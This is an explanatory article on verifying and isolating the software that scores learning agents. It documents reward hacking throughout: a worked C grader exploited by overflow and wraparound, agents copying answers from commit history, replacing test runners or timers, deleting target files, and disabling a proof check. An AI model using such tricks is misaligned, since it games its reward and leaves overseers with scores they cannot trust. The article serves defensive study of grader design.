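# Formal Verification and Component Testing for Learning Agents

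## How a software bug becomes a source of reward

Formal verification and component testing are two ways of checking whether software is reliable. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a program meets a precise statement of what it must do. Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and examining the output. Engineers have long used both on aircraft systems and operating systems. There is an additional reason to use them on learning agents, which are programs that change their own behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Software computes that reward, and if a bug produces a high reward, the agent can learn to trigger it.

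When an agent gets a high measured reward in a way the designer did not intend, such as by exploiting a software bug, researchers call it reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) treats reward hacking as one of five practical research problems and suggests, among other remedies, "careful engineering" of the agent's software. The paper covers this suggestion in one short paragraph, but putting it into practice draws on decades of work in programming languages, operating systems and computer security.

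### The loop and the software that runs it

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, from Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject, describes the standard setup. At each time step t, the agent receives a representation of the environment's state, S_t, and picks an action, A_t. One step later, it receives a reward, R_{t+1}, which is a single number, and the next state, S_{t+1}. The agent tries to maximize its expected return. In the simplest case, the return is the sum R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + … + R_T, where T is the last step. The function p(s′, r | s, a) describes the environment completely by giving the probability of landing in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s.

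The reward r is part of p, and p does not separately represent the reward the designer intended. If the code that computes r contains a bug, then p for the system as built contains the bug too, and the best policy for that p may be one that triggers it. Sutton and Barto place the reward computation outside the agent, "beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This boundary is a textbook convention that someone has to enforce in a running system, usually with more software.

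The training of coding agents, language models that edit files and run commands, shows how much software that is. Each task gives the agent a code repository frozen at some past moment and a description of a fault to fix. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a service that supplies sandboxes for such training, follows one attempt through. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach, and the agent works inside one. When it stops, the trainer extracts its changes as a patch, applies the patch in a separate grading sandbox and runs tests there. The tests produce the reward, and the learner updates the model from finished, graded groups of attempts. Six parts are at work:

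| Part | Job | How a fault there can affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The trained network: takes in observations, puts out actions | Causes no false reward alone, but learns to use faults elsewhere |
| Training code | Adjusts the policy from attempts and their rewards | Credits a reward to the wrong attempt |
| Environment | Holds the files, tools or simulated world that actions change | Allows the goal state to come about without the work |
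| Grader | Turns behaviour or a submission into a score | Returns a wrong number |
| Harness | Passes observations in, carries actions out, calls the grader | Counts a crash or a missing result as a pass |
| Operating system | Controls access to memory, files and networks | Lets the agent's process write to the grader's files |

Terms vary between teams. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes an agent harness, which lets a model act, from an evaluation harness, which runs the tasks and grades the outputs; "harness" alone can mean either. *Orchard* (2026), an open-source training framework, has a policy trainer, an inference service that runs the latest policy, a sandbox service and a "loop driver" between them. A component's internals can also be hidden from the rest of the system. In *SAIL* (2026), the training system treats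 each harness as a black box with its own prompts, tools and stopping conditions, and receives only the model requests and the resulting record.

The policy is always a trained network, and the grader sometimes is one (Anthropic lists model-based graders alongside code-based and human ones). The remaining parts are ordinary programs, and a code-based grader is often a small program, so proof and systematic testing are plausible for these components.

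### The 2016 argument and its remedy

Amodei and colleagues open their discussion of reward hacking with an agent that discovers a buffer overflow in its reward function and can use it to get an extremely high reward. A buffer overflow is a write past the end of a block of memory, which changes whatever data lies next to it. The programmer sees a defect, but Amodei and colleagues argue that for the agent it is "simply how the environment works", and exploiting it is as valid a strategy as any other. This is close to a restatement of how the loop defines the environment, because nothing in the number R_{t+1} shows whether the reward was intended or accidental.

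"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists six general causes of reward hacking, two of which apply directly to software. Under "complicated systems", the paper argues that a workable hack becomes more likely as the agent and its available strategies grow more complex, much as bugs become more likely in a more complex program. Under "environmental embedding", it notes that even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, must be computed somewhere physical, such as in a sensor or a set of transistors. An agent with a broad enough range of actions could tamper with that hardware, and the paper considers this form of reward hacking particularly hard to avoid.

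Many cases of reward hacking involve no bug. For example, an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no messes can close its eyes, even though the code that counts visible messes works correctly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed reward signals, which require changing what the designer rewards, from environments with glitches or missing constraints, which require repairing the environment, but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. Careful engineering can fix glitches, but it doesn't stop the robot from earning reward by closing its eyes.

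The "Careful Engineering" paragraph tentatively describes one of ten suggested approaches. Very careful engineering might prevent some kinds of reward hacking, including the buffer overflow. Formal verification or practical testing of parts of the system is likely to be valuable, perhaps with help from other machine learning systems. Security techniques that use a sandbox to isolate the agent from its reward signal could also be useful, and here the paragraph cites Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy's work on containing advanced AI. As in software engineering generally, these methods will not catch every possible bug, but it may be possible to create a highly reliable "core" agent that could ensure reasonable behaviour from the rest of the agent.

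The word "parts" matters here. The same paper praises the formal verification of an aircraft collision avoidance system but adds that such verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning systems. The realistic targets for verification are therefore the grader, the harness and the code underneath them.

The term "core" appears only once, in that last sentence, and is not defined. The paper doesn't specify what the core contains, whether it learns, how it would constrain everything else, or what counts as reasonable behaviour. How promising the idea is depends heavily on how one interprets it.

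### A grader with a hole in it

A small invented grader written in C illustrates the overflow. A submission is a count n followed by n values, meant to be answers to eight questions. The grader computes the score, then copies the values into a record.

```c
struct record {
    int32_t result[8];    /* bytes 0 to 31  */
    int32_t score;        /* bytes 32 to 35 */
};

int32_t grade(struct record *r, uint32_t n, const int32_t *value)
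{
    r->score = count_correct(n, value);   /* from 0 to 8 */
    for (uint32_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        r->result[i] = value[i];          /* nothing limits i to 7 */
    return r->score;
}
```

Each value takes four bytes, so `result[i]` starts at byte 4i of the record. With n = 8, the last write covers bytes 28 to 31, which are still inside the array. With n = 9, the loop also writes to `result[8]`, which is past the end of the array and starts at byte 32, where the score is stored. If the ninth value is 1,000,000, the grader returns 1,000,000, whatever the other eight values were.

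This assumes that the score is stored directly after the array and that the compiler carries out each write as the programmer wrote it. C does not define what happens when a program writes outside an array, so with another compiler the program might crash or show no visible effect. The weakness is well known. MITRE's *CWE-787*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives as its simplest example a three-element array that receives a fourth element, and it warns that an overflow can overwrite nearby variables and so alter a program's state. The submission can cause this overflow without any hidden program code, by including one more number than the array can hold.

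An obvious repair is to check the size before copying. The array holds 32 bytes and each value needs four, so a programmer might add this at the top:

```c
    if (n * 4 > 32)
        return 0;         /* reject the submission */
```

For n = 9, the product is 36 and the grader rejects the submission. But n is a 32-bit number, and 32-bit arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 2^32, which programmers call integer wraparound. If n is 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, then n × 4 is exactly 2^32, which wraps to 0. Because 0 is not greater than 32, the check accepts the count.

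The check accepts n whenever the remainder of n after division by 2^30 is at most 8. It therefore accepts nine legitimate values (0 to 8) and 27 illegitimate ones. MITRE's *CWE-190*, the catalogue's entry on wraparound, describes the same arithmetic in version 3.3 of OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program. The program multiplied a count of 1,073,741,824 by a size of 4, got zero, and requested zero bytes of memory. The loop that followed wrote past the end of that allocation.

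In the grader, the ninth write again overwrites the score. The loop then continues for about a billion more writes, and on most machines the program would crash well before finishing. The agent's reward depends on how the harness handles the crash. If the harness counts a crash as a failure, the submission receives no reward. If the record is in shared memory and the harness reads the score from there even after a crash, the planted value becomes the reward.

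### Specification, test, proof and trusted base

A specification states precisely what a component must do or never do. The grader's specification could require it to reject the submission and write nothing if n is greater than 8. Otherwise, the grader would have to copy the n values into the first n places of `result`, write to no other memory except to store the score, and return the number of correct answers.

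A test runs the grader on particular inputs and compares the results with the specification. A sensible tester would try n = 0, 8, 9, 10, 100 and 1,000, and the flawed repair passes every one. Choosing n at random hardly helps, because a random 32-bit count is one of the 27 bad values only about once in 159 million tries. A computer could show whether the size check alone is correct by trying all 4.3 billion counts. It could not test the whole grader this way, because eight 32-bit values already allow 2^256 combinations.

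A proof covers all allowed inputs by argument. If a direct comparison that rejects any n above 8 replaces the flawed check, the argument that the loop cannot overwrite the score is short. Inside the loop, i is less than n, and n is at most 8, so i is at most 7. The last byte the loop can write is byte 31, and the score begins at byte 32. For the flawed check, the same argument must infer "n is at most 8" from "n × 4 is at most 32". That inference is valid for unlimited whole numbers but not for 32-bit integers, so a proof checker that models machine arithmetic correctly will reject it. A checker that treated n as an unlimited whole number would accept the proof, and the bug would remain.

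That model of arithmetic is part of the trusted base, which is everything that the proof does not cover but that must be correct for a guarantee to hold. For this grader, the trusted base also includes the processor, the proof-checking program, usually the compiler, and the operating system that keeps other processes out of the record. It also includes the function `count_correct` until someone proves it correct.

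*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives the general form of such theorems: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. A verified system can still go wrong because φ is false in the real world, as when another process can write to the grader's record, or because ψ is a poor statement of what people wanted. If the specification required only that the grader never write outside its record, the original code with n = 9 would meet it, because the score is inside the record. According to Russell and colleagues, verification engineers commonly observe that correct specifications can be harder to write than correct code.

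### What training adds

A person who accidentally submits nine answers to an eight-question quiz gets an absurd score, and someone may notice and fix the program. If a learning agent does the same during training, the reward makes it more likely to do so again. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that a reward captures only part of the objective, so training strengthens a trick that scores well just as it strengthens a genuine fix.

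Group relative policy optimization, the training method in *Sandman*, compares the rewards of several attempts at one task and makes the above-average attempts more likely. Each attempt's weight is usually its distance from the group average divided by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight attempts legitimately score 5 and the eighth sends a ninth value of 1,000,000, the overflow gets a weight of about +2.6 and each legitimate attempt gets about −0.4. The update therefore makes the policy more likely to repeat the overflow and less likely to repeat the legitimate attempts. These weights don't depend on the size of the false score, so capping the reward at 8, another remedy on the 2016 list, would not change them.

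The number of attempts matters too. If a policy triggers a bug once in 100,000 attempts on average, the chance that it never does so in a million attempts is only about one in 22,000, and if training rewards a single hit, the next becomes more likely. Language models also don't pick their inputs evenly at random. The count 1,073,741,824, which defeats the flawed repair, plays the same role in MITRE's public entry, so the odds of one in 159 million probably far understate the chance that an agent trained on such pages would try it.

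The bugs worth finding also change as the agent improves. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), on rewards for coding agents, reports that closing known leaks before training is not enough, because improving policies may discover shortcuts that are hard to anticipate. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes another training system for coding agents, reports shortcuts by which agents exposed grading information, and environment failures that made the reward independent of the agent's actions. In an early version of the tasks in *Incident-Arena* (2026), an agent used a flaw in the environment to run its own code on the machine that held the grader.

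## Bugs that learning agents have exploited

Reports of learning systems gaining from software faults go back to at least the 1990s. The faults fall into five classes. A memory error lets a program use memory it isn't entitled to, or old data left in memory it was given. An arithmetic error makes a computed number differ from the one the formula should give. A logic error is a wrong decision, such as counting a crash as a pass, in code that handles memory and numbers properly. A boundary leak gives the agent access to the grader or the answers. A specification error causes code that meets the specification to reward the wrong behaviour.

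### Arithmetic errors in simulators

Many of the older cases come from evolutionary algorithms. Such an algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each with a fitness function, and copies the best ones with random changes. The fitness score serves the same purpose as reward in reinforcement learning. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand stories of surprising results, selected from 90 submissions.

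In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolution to design software for stopping aircraft that land on a carrier deck. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software adjusts the pressure on two drums attached to it. A good controller stops the aircraft without putting too much stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot, and a simulator estimated those stresses. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The controllers were creating forces so large that the calculation overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero. Zero force meant no stress, so the controllers received perfect scores even though they would have been terrible at stopping a real aircraft.

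Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, but they describe numbers that roll over to zero, as in integer wraparound. Standard floating-point numbers overflow to infinity. Either way, the fault is of the same kind as the flawed size check in the scoring example. In Feldt's simulator, the wrong number fed directly into the score, so no memory had to change. Lehman and colleagues don't describe the repair, but they credit the episode with early ideas about using evolution to find bugs in software.

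In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated swimming creatures, some of which exploited errors in his physics simulator. The simulator advanced in small time steps using Euler's method, a simple approximation whose errors grow when bodies move fast. By twitching small body parts quickly, these creatures gained enough energy from the errors to move through the water at high speed. A proof that Sims's code implemented Euler's method correctly would not have revealed the problem, because the method was too inaccurate for those movements. In later work by Nick Cheney and others, the simulator took larger time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Creatures evolved to have only a few cells, so that they sank slightly into the ground between steps and vibrated along on the force that pushed them out. Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum creature size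 and changed how the time step was calculated.

### A game bug that nobody has traced

The best-known video game case is harder to classify. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks to play Atari games with an evolution strategy, a simple method from the 1970s. At each step, their program made 798 randomly altered copies of a network with about 1.7 million parameters, played the game with each copy, and moved the network towards a weighted average of the 50 best, judged only by game score.

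In Q\*bert, one trained network completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms blinked and the score rose to nearly a million points, but the game didn't advance to the second level. The previous best score was about 24,000. The researchers found the bug by watching the trained networks play. The network couldn't trigger it reliably and scored low in 22 of 30 evaluation games.

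Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that they did not know why the game behaved this way. In the forum thread *qbert infinite points* (mckafka99, 2018), one player reported reproducing the bug on a real console, which suggests the fault is in the game, not the researchers' emulator. Another player guessed that the game corrupts a memory location at the end of the level, but nobody in the thread traced the cause. The bug could be a logic error or a memory error. None of these accounts reports a fix.

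The same experiments produced a second trick, and the accounts of it disagree. The player jumps off the pyramid next to an enemy, which follows and dies. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the player loses a life but earns enough points for an extra one, so the game's rules are working as written. Lehman and colleagues describe a bug in which the game fails to count the lost life, and a player in the forum thread remembers it that way too. Without the game's code, it is hard to tell which account is right, and therefore whether the trick exploits a bug.

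### The answer left in memory

In February 2025, the company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write faster kernels. A kernel here is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), often to perform one operation of a neural network. A grader for kernels typically runs a reference version written in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, then runs the candidate, compares the two outputs and measures the candidate's speed.

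Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times, but outside analysts could not verify them. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels found that the system had avoided the correctness check. The news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code".

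That phrase doesn't specify the mechanism, but it closely fits a flaw found in other kernel graders. Running the reference leaves correct answers in GPU memory. If the grader releases that memory too early, a candidate that requests space for its own output may receive the same block with the answers still in it. The candidate can then pass without computing all of its output. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes this flaw and a fix, in which the harness keeps the reference output's memory allocated until the comparison is finished so that the candidate can't receive it.

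In this memory error, the candidate uses memory that it owns but never filled. The grader may access memory correctly throughout. Unlike a buffer overflow, the error involves no write past the end of a block, so checking the bounds of every access would not catch it.

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues at Sakana (2025) later ran their system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the standard benchmark for CUDA kernels. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times. Their replacement benchmark varies the starting values and input settings so that hard-coded answers fail. They also tuned language models to screen kernels before they are run. The screen for memory-access faults was right about 80% of the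 time on a balanced set of 30 kernels, which may save GPU time but is not accurate enough to be the only check.

### Logic errors in graders

Learning agents have exploited many more logic errors than memory errors in kernel graders. A GPU can run work in several queues, called streams, at once. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model that learned during reinforcement learning to move work to extra streams that the grader's timer didn't wait for. GitHub users found another exploit. The submitted code returned an object that did its computation only when the grader compared it with the reference, after the timing had ended. The developers responded by checking that each output was an ordinary array with storage already allocated. Some submissions also saved an earlier answer and returned it for new inputs. A few of these answers wrongly passed because the comparison allowed small differences.

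*Kevin* (2025) describes another model trained to write kernels, which put a faulty kernel inside an error handler that ran PyTorch's own version whenever the kernel failed, so a failure still produced a correct output. The developers gave zero reward to any submission that contained the words `try` or `except`. That filter also rejects legitimate error handling, and it misses other ways of handing the work to PyTorch. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists several from a later training run, such as calling the standard operation and then passing its result through a custom kernel that only copies it. In all these cases the outputs were correct, but the graders did not adequately check which code had produced them.

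In an older experiment with GenProg, a tool that uses evolution to repair faulty programs, the fitness function compared each program's output with target output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although manual inspection showed that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the target files when it ran, and the fitness function gave every candidate a perfect score when the files were missing. Either blocking candidates from changing the target files or treating missing files as a failure would have prevented the false scores.

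A grader that treats every crash as a failure can still go wrong if the agent can make another program crash. At a student tournament in 1997, programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and forfeited. They had accepted a coordinate without checking whether they could handle it, but they had not used memory they weren't allowed to access.

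### Leaks across a boundary

In the benchmark SWE-bench, a model must fix a reported bug in a real code repository. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed a score of 81.4%, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from the repository's commit history. Even a perfect grader would have passed the copied patches, because they were correct. The flaw was that the model could read the answers, and removing the later commits from its environment fixes it.

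*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU kernels, reports submissions that replaced the timing functions while running. Its harness now compares the memory addresses of those functions before and after each run. It also runs each submission in a separate process so one can't affect the next.

To find out how common such flaws are, Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, an automated auditor that searches a benchmark for flaws and then writes a working exploit. On ten popular agent benchmarks, it reported 219 distinct flaws and got nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks. Because BenchJack looks for exploits on purpose, these results show what an agent could do, not how often agents have learned to do it. Each of the ten benchmarks had at least one boundary problem among its main flaws: the agent and the grader shared an environment, the agent could access the answers,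 the grader ran the agent's data as code, or the grader relied on output that the agent could alter.

Patching worked only where the original design was sound. After one round of patches, almost all the original exploits failed, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again. The patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks. Further rounds brought that share below 10% on all four, and to zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, although BenchJack could still have missed some exploits. For the benchmarks outside these four, Wang and colleagues conclude that the designers need to move the boundary, because patches to the existing code are easy to bypass.

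### Specifications that reward the wrong thing

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted it to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20% more than human players. The score counter was accurate, but the researchers had wrongly assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations or feedback as possible remedies.

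A test suite can also be a faulty specification. When GenProg was given a sorting program to repair, the tests checked only that the output was in order, so it produced a program that always returned an empty list, which is never out of order. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes a recent case involving ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. All the test inputs were positive, so the correct output was always the same as the input. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted code that returned the input untouched, and the grader recorded a 374-fold speedup, the highest in the benchmark. The submission also contained a working kernel as a fallback, which is fairly good evidence that the model could do the task properly.

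Including negative numbers in the test inputs would expose the ReLU shortcut. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) proposes a more systematic fix, in which developers declare every input shape a kernel must support and generate tests from the declaration. It applies this to Sakana's kernels, some of which worked on the benchmark's inputs but failed on other inputs of the same declared kind. The paper does not claim to eliminate reward hacking. Generated tests check only what developers remember to declare, and a declaration of input shapes would not have revealed that negative numbers were missing.

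### Which methods remove which bugs

| Class | Recorded cases | What can remove it | What can leave it in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory error | Reference answers left in GPU memory; probably Sakana's "memory exploit" | Memory-safe languages or a proof, for bad accesses; clearing or withholding old data, for leftovers | Bounds checks alone, when the problem is leftover data |
| Arithmetic error | Feldt's brake controller; Sims's swimmers | Range checks, tests at extreme values, proofs that model machine arithmetic and approximation error | Memory safety; proofs that assume exact numbers |
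| Logic error | Work hidden from the timer; missing files that count as a match | Failing closed, tests that force crashes and missing data, proof against a full specification | Memory safety; a sandbox around the agent |
| Leak across a boundary | Fixes copied from commit history; replaced timing functions | Separate processes or machines, fewer permissions, removing answers from the agent's environment | A proof of the grader's code alone |
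| Wrong specification | The boat race; ReLU with positive inputs only | Changing what earns reward, human review of behaviour, broader test inputs | Proof, memory safety and sandboxing |

The classes can overlap. GenProg's deleted files, for example, belong under both logic and boundaries.

### How many were memory errors

Only two of these cases, the leftover reference answers and Sakana's exploit, have public descriptions that point to a memory error, and they may well be the same flaw. The Q\*bert case could also involve a memory error, but nobody has shown that it does. No case here is known to involve an overflow that changes the reward, which is the example Amodei and colleagues used.

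The larger collections also don't identify memory-safety errors as a source of exploits. Lehman and colleagues include six stories in their category for evolution that exposes bugs, and they trace none of them to a read or write outside permitted memory. *SOL-ExecBench* lists eight kinds of exploit, which involve hidden work, saved answers, replaced functions and reduced numerical precision. Wang and colleagues derived eight classes of flaw from past incidents, and memory safety isn't one of them.

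These collections contain only what people noticed. Feldt became suspicious because his results were too good, and GenProg's sudden perfect scores raised suspicion for the same reason. An overflow that raised a score from 5 to 7 might go unnoticed. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, counts an exploit attempt only when the agent's commands themselves show its purpose, and reviewers then check each finding by hand. This rule is a sensible way to avoid false accusations, but it could also miss an overflow that looked like a badly formed submission. Many current graders are Python scripts, which give an agent few chances to cause an overflow because ordinary Python code checks array bounds automatically. For these reasons, the record is weak evidence about graders written in C.

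The 2016 argument that an agent treats a bug as part of its environment applies to all the implementation faults described here. But the overflow is a poor guide to which bug to look for first. The main flaws that Wang and colleagues list suggest that all ten benchmarks would have remained open to attack even if their graders had been rewritten in a memory-safe language.

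## Separating the agent from the code that scores it

To move that boundary, an engineer first has to know every route by which the agent's work can affect its score, and some are easy to miss. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, that doesn't need to change any tests. The agent replaces a download utility. When the test setup later calls that utility, the replacement installs a modified test runner that reports success whether or not the agent solved the task.

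### A procedure for the reward path

Recent designs for separating agents from graders differ in detail but follow roughly the same procedure:

1. List every resource that can affect the score. This includes the answers, the tests, every program the tests call, the place where the score is stored, caches, and any network service within reach.
2. Give each resource one owner, either the agent or the grader.
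3. Name the only objects that may cross from the agent to the grader, and limit their size and format.
4. Run the grader in a separate environment that starts from a clean copy.
5. Collect the score only from a source that the agent can't write to.
6. Fail closed, which means treating a crash, a timeout or malformed output as a failure and never as a pass.
7. Reset everything between runs, so that no file, process or cached result carries over.

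In the scoring example, the answer key, the record and the C code belong to the grader, and only the submission passes from the agent to the grader. Failing closed stops the billion-value submission. The nine-value submission still works because it arrives by the permitted route and causes the overflow inside the grader's own clean environment. To stop it, the harness must reject any submission with more than eight values before the C code runs, or someone must fix the grader.

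Listing the files that may pass from the agent to the grader is harder for a coding task than for a quiz. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, start by running a known good solution in a disposable environment and recording which files it changes. The list is deliberately broad. In one task it let through the agent's whole working directory, including test files that replaced the genuine ones, and a later repair cut the list to the one source file that mattered. Harbor (2026), a framework for running agent tasks, lets task authors list the files to copy into a separate grading sandbox. The grader can then check only those files, so it can't check whether a server that the agent was supposed to start is running.

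Failing closed requires a rule about what counts as the agent's failure. In SplitBench, the framework that Houlamy and colleagues built, a crash, timeout or malformed result in the environment that runs the agent's code counts as a wrong answer, because the agent's code controls everything there. If the container software breaks down, the attempt is invalid and gets no verdict. An agent that could cause invalid attempts on purpose could erase the ones it expected to fail. Existing graders don't always fail closed. When Houlamy and colleagues compared SplitBench with the original graders of two benchmarks, they found five attempts at one task that the original grader had passed even though the tests had crashed.

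Resets matter within a run as well as between runs. One Terminal-Bench task tests a program that has a Python side and a C side. The original tests run the Python side and then the C side in the same environment, so the Python code can replace the compiled C program with one that prints the expected answer. SplitBench prevents this by running each test, or each group of tests that belong together, in a fresh environment.

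### BenchShield's model of a run

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) turns much of this procedure into a model that a computer can check. The model divides a run into six phases: setup, the agent's work, the handoff to the grader, grading, collection of the reward, and release of logs or feedback. It tracks only events that can affect the reward, such as a resource becoming visible to the agent, the agent changing a resource, or the harness reading a score. It omits individual commands and file permissions, which keeps it small. For each task, a configuration file assigns the real files and services to their owners and lists the permitted handoffs.

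A run must satisfy seven integrity conditions:

| Condition | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| I1, observation | Protected information stays hidden from the agent | The agent copies a fix from the commit history |
| I2, authority | The agent controls nothing that belongs to the grader | The agent replaces the timing functions |
| I3, handoff | The agent's work reaches the grader only through declared objects | The grader loads an undeclared settings file |
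| I4, reward provenance | The score comes from the grader's trusted output | The harness reads a score file that the agent can edit |
| I5, failure handling | Crashes, timeouts, skipped tests and malformed output fail closed | Missing target files count as a match |
| I6, release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftover state leak nothing and affect no later run | A cached answer survives into the next run |
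| I7, semantic adequacy | An accepted result means what the benchmark intended | A ReLU kernel passes by returning its input |

Two runs from Terminal-Bench 3 show why the list has to go beyond isolation. Both had a separate grader, and both received the full reward of 1.00. In one, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step of a formal proof. The agent submitted an invalid proof with source code that switched off Lean's final check. The grader rebuilt the project from scratch, but this did not restore the check because the setting that disabled it was part of the submission. In the other run, the agent had to work out which billing records referred to the same customer. It found the hidden answers in a public repository and converted them into the required format. The file was correct and the agent submitted it through the permitted route, so comparing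 it with the answers could not show that the agent had copied them.

Zheng and colleagues wrote the model in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the steps between them. A program called TLC explores every state that the finite model can reach. It checks that configurations meant to be safe never reach a state that violates any of the conditions I1 to I6. It also checks that at least one honest path remains open, because a benchmark that rejected every submission would never record a false success but would be useless. When the researchers remove a protection, TLC should produce a step-by-step example of the resulting violation.

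These checks establish facts about the model, but not that a real container enforces its file permissions or that the configuration file describes the task correctly. When such theorems are written in Russell and colleagues' form, the real backend's behaviour is part of the assumptions φ. Zheng and colleagues accordingly include the host machine, the operating system, the container software and BenchShield's own components in the trusted base. The model records I7 as a question for someone to review and does not enforce it.

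### What BenchShield found in recorded runs

To study how agents exploit benchmarks, Zheng and colleagues assembled 456 trajectories, which are records of everything an agent did in a run, from more than 31,000 public runs. Three annotators reviewed each trajectory and settled their disagreements. They found reward hacking in 314 of the 456, or 69%.

The 69% doesn't measure how often agents cheat, because the corpus contains only runs with complete records and includes exploits that people had asked agents to attempt. The corpus is also lopsided. Checks run by the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 3 contributed 383 trajectories, while SkillsBench and ClawsBench, two benchmarks that together supplied over 31,000 runs, contributed the other 73. Dividing 314 by 31,000, which gives about 1%, doesn't produce a cheating rate either, because the remaining runs have no adjudicated labels. The sample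 therefore doesn't support the claim in BenchShield's introduction that the 69% confirms the scale of the problem.

The corpus is better evidence of how exploits unfold. The median first exploit attempt came 60% of the way through the run, after legitimate work, and the median first success came at 76%. Many exploits combined several flaws. In 110 episodes, the flaw that let the agent in differed from the one that produced the reward, and in at least 34 of these the last step was a failure that the grader counted as a pass. A grader that fails closed can therefore stop an exploit that began with a different flaw.

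BenchShield looks for such routes in two ways. The first is a static analysis, done before any run, that examines the task's files and traces where agent-controlled data or protected information could flow. Zheng and colleagues compared this analysis with BenchJack, the automated auditor from Wang and colleagues, with BenchJack's exploit-writing step turned off. The table gives the share of known exploit routes that each tool recovered in full, first pooled over five trials and then for an average single trial.

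| Benchmark | BenchJack, five trials | BenchShield, five trials | BenchJack, one trial | BenchShield, one trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 25% | 88% | 25% | 73% |
| ClawsBench | 94% | 100% | 94% | 95% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 23% | 77% | 19% | 66% |

BenchShield's advantage on SkillsBench and Terminal-Bench 3 is large even in a single trial. ClawsBench is an easy case because its twelve tasks are variants of one environment. The comparison calls for some caution because the researchers had to translate BenchJack's findings into BenchShield's seven conditions, which could have lowered BenchJack's score, and because the figures count the known routes each tool found but not its false alarms. Both tools had more trouble naming the exact channel the agent used. On Terminal-Bench 3, BenchShield named it for 43% of the links and BenchJack for 16%, again over five trials.

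A task can contain a flaw that a particular agent never uses, so BenchShield also records evidence from the infrastructure during the run. In 144 test cases, it had to distinguish honest runs of safe tasks, honest runs of flawed tasks, and replayed exploits. It reached a verdict in 126 cases and was right in 121, for a reported accuracy of 96%. Counting the 18 abstentions as misses would lower accuracy to 84%. BenchShield wrongly flagged three honest runs but never certified an exploit as clean. Certifying an exploit is the more dangerous error when the score is used for training.

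The reported baseline, a language model that saw only the task, the agent's transcript and the result, was right 36% of the time. The gap between this figure and the accuracy with infrastructure evidence exaggerates the benefit of that evidence, because the model judged a separate sample and answered a yes-or-no question, on which random guessing would average 50%. Its failure still suggests that nobody should rely on a transcript and a language model alone to certify a run.

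### Which isolation measures remove which routes

Zheng and colleagues then asked which exploits in the corpus each of six common isolation mechanisms would have made impossible on its own. The results below are shares of the tasks that had an exploited route of the given kind.

| Mechanism | What it removed on its own |
|---|---|
| Separate environment for the grader | 82–95% under each of I1 to I4; the only mechanism with any effect on I6 |
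| Hiding the grader's files until grading | Most of what a separate environment removed under I1 |
| Read-only task files | About a third under I2 |
| Unprivileged user account for the agent | Roughly half under I1 and I2 |
| Restricting system calls and special privileges | 2% |
| Blocking outgoing network traffic | 2% |

None of the six removed anything under I5 or I7. A separate environment controls access to the grader, but it doesn't fix a grader that treats a crash as a pass or measures the wrong thing.

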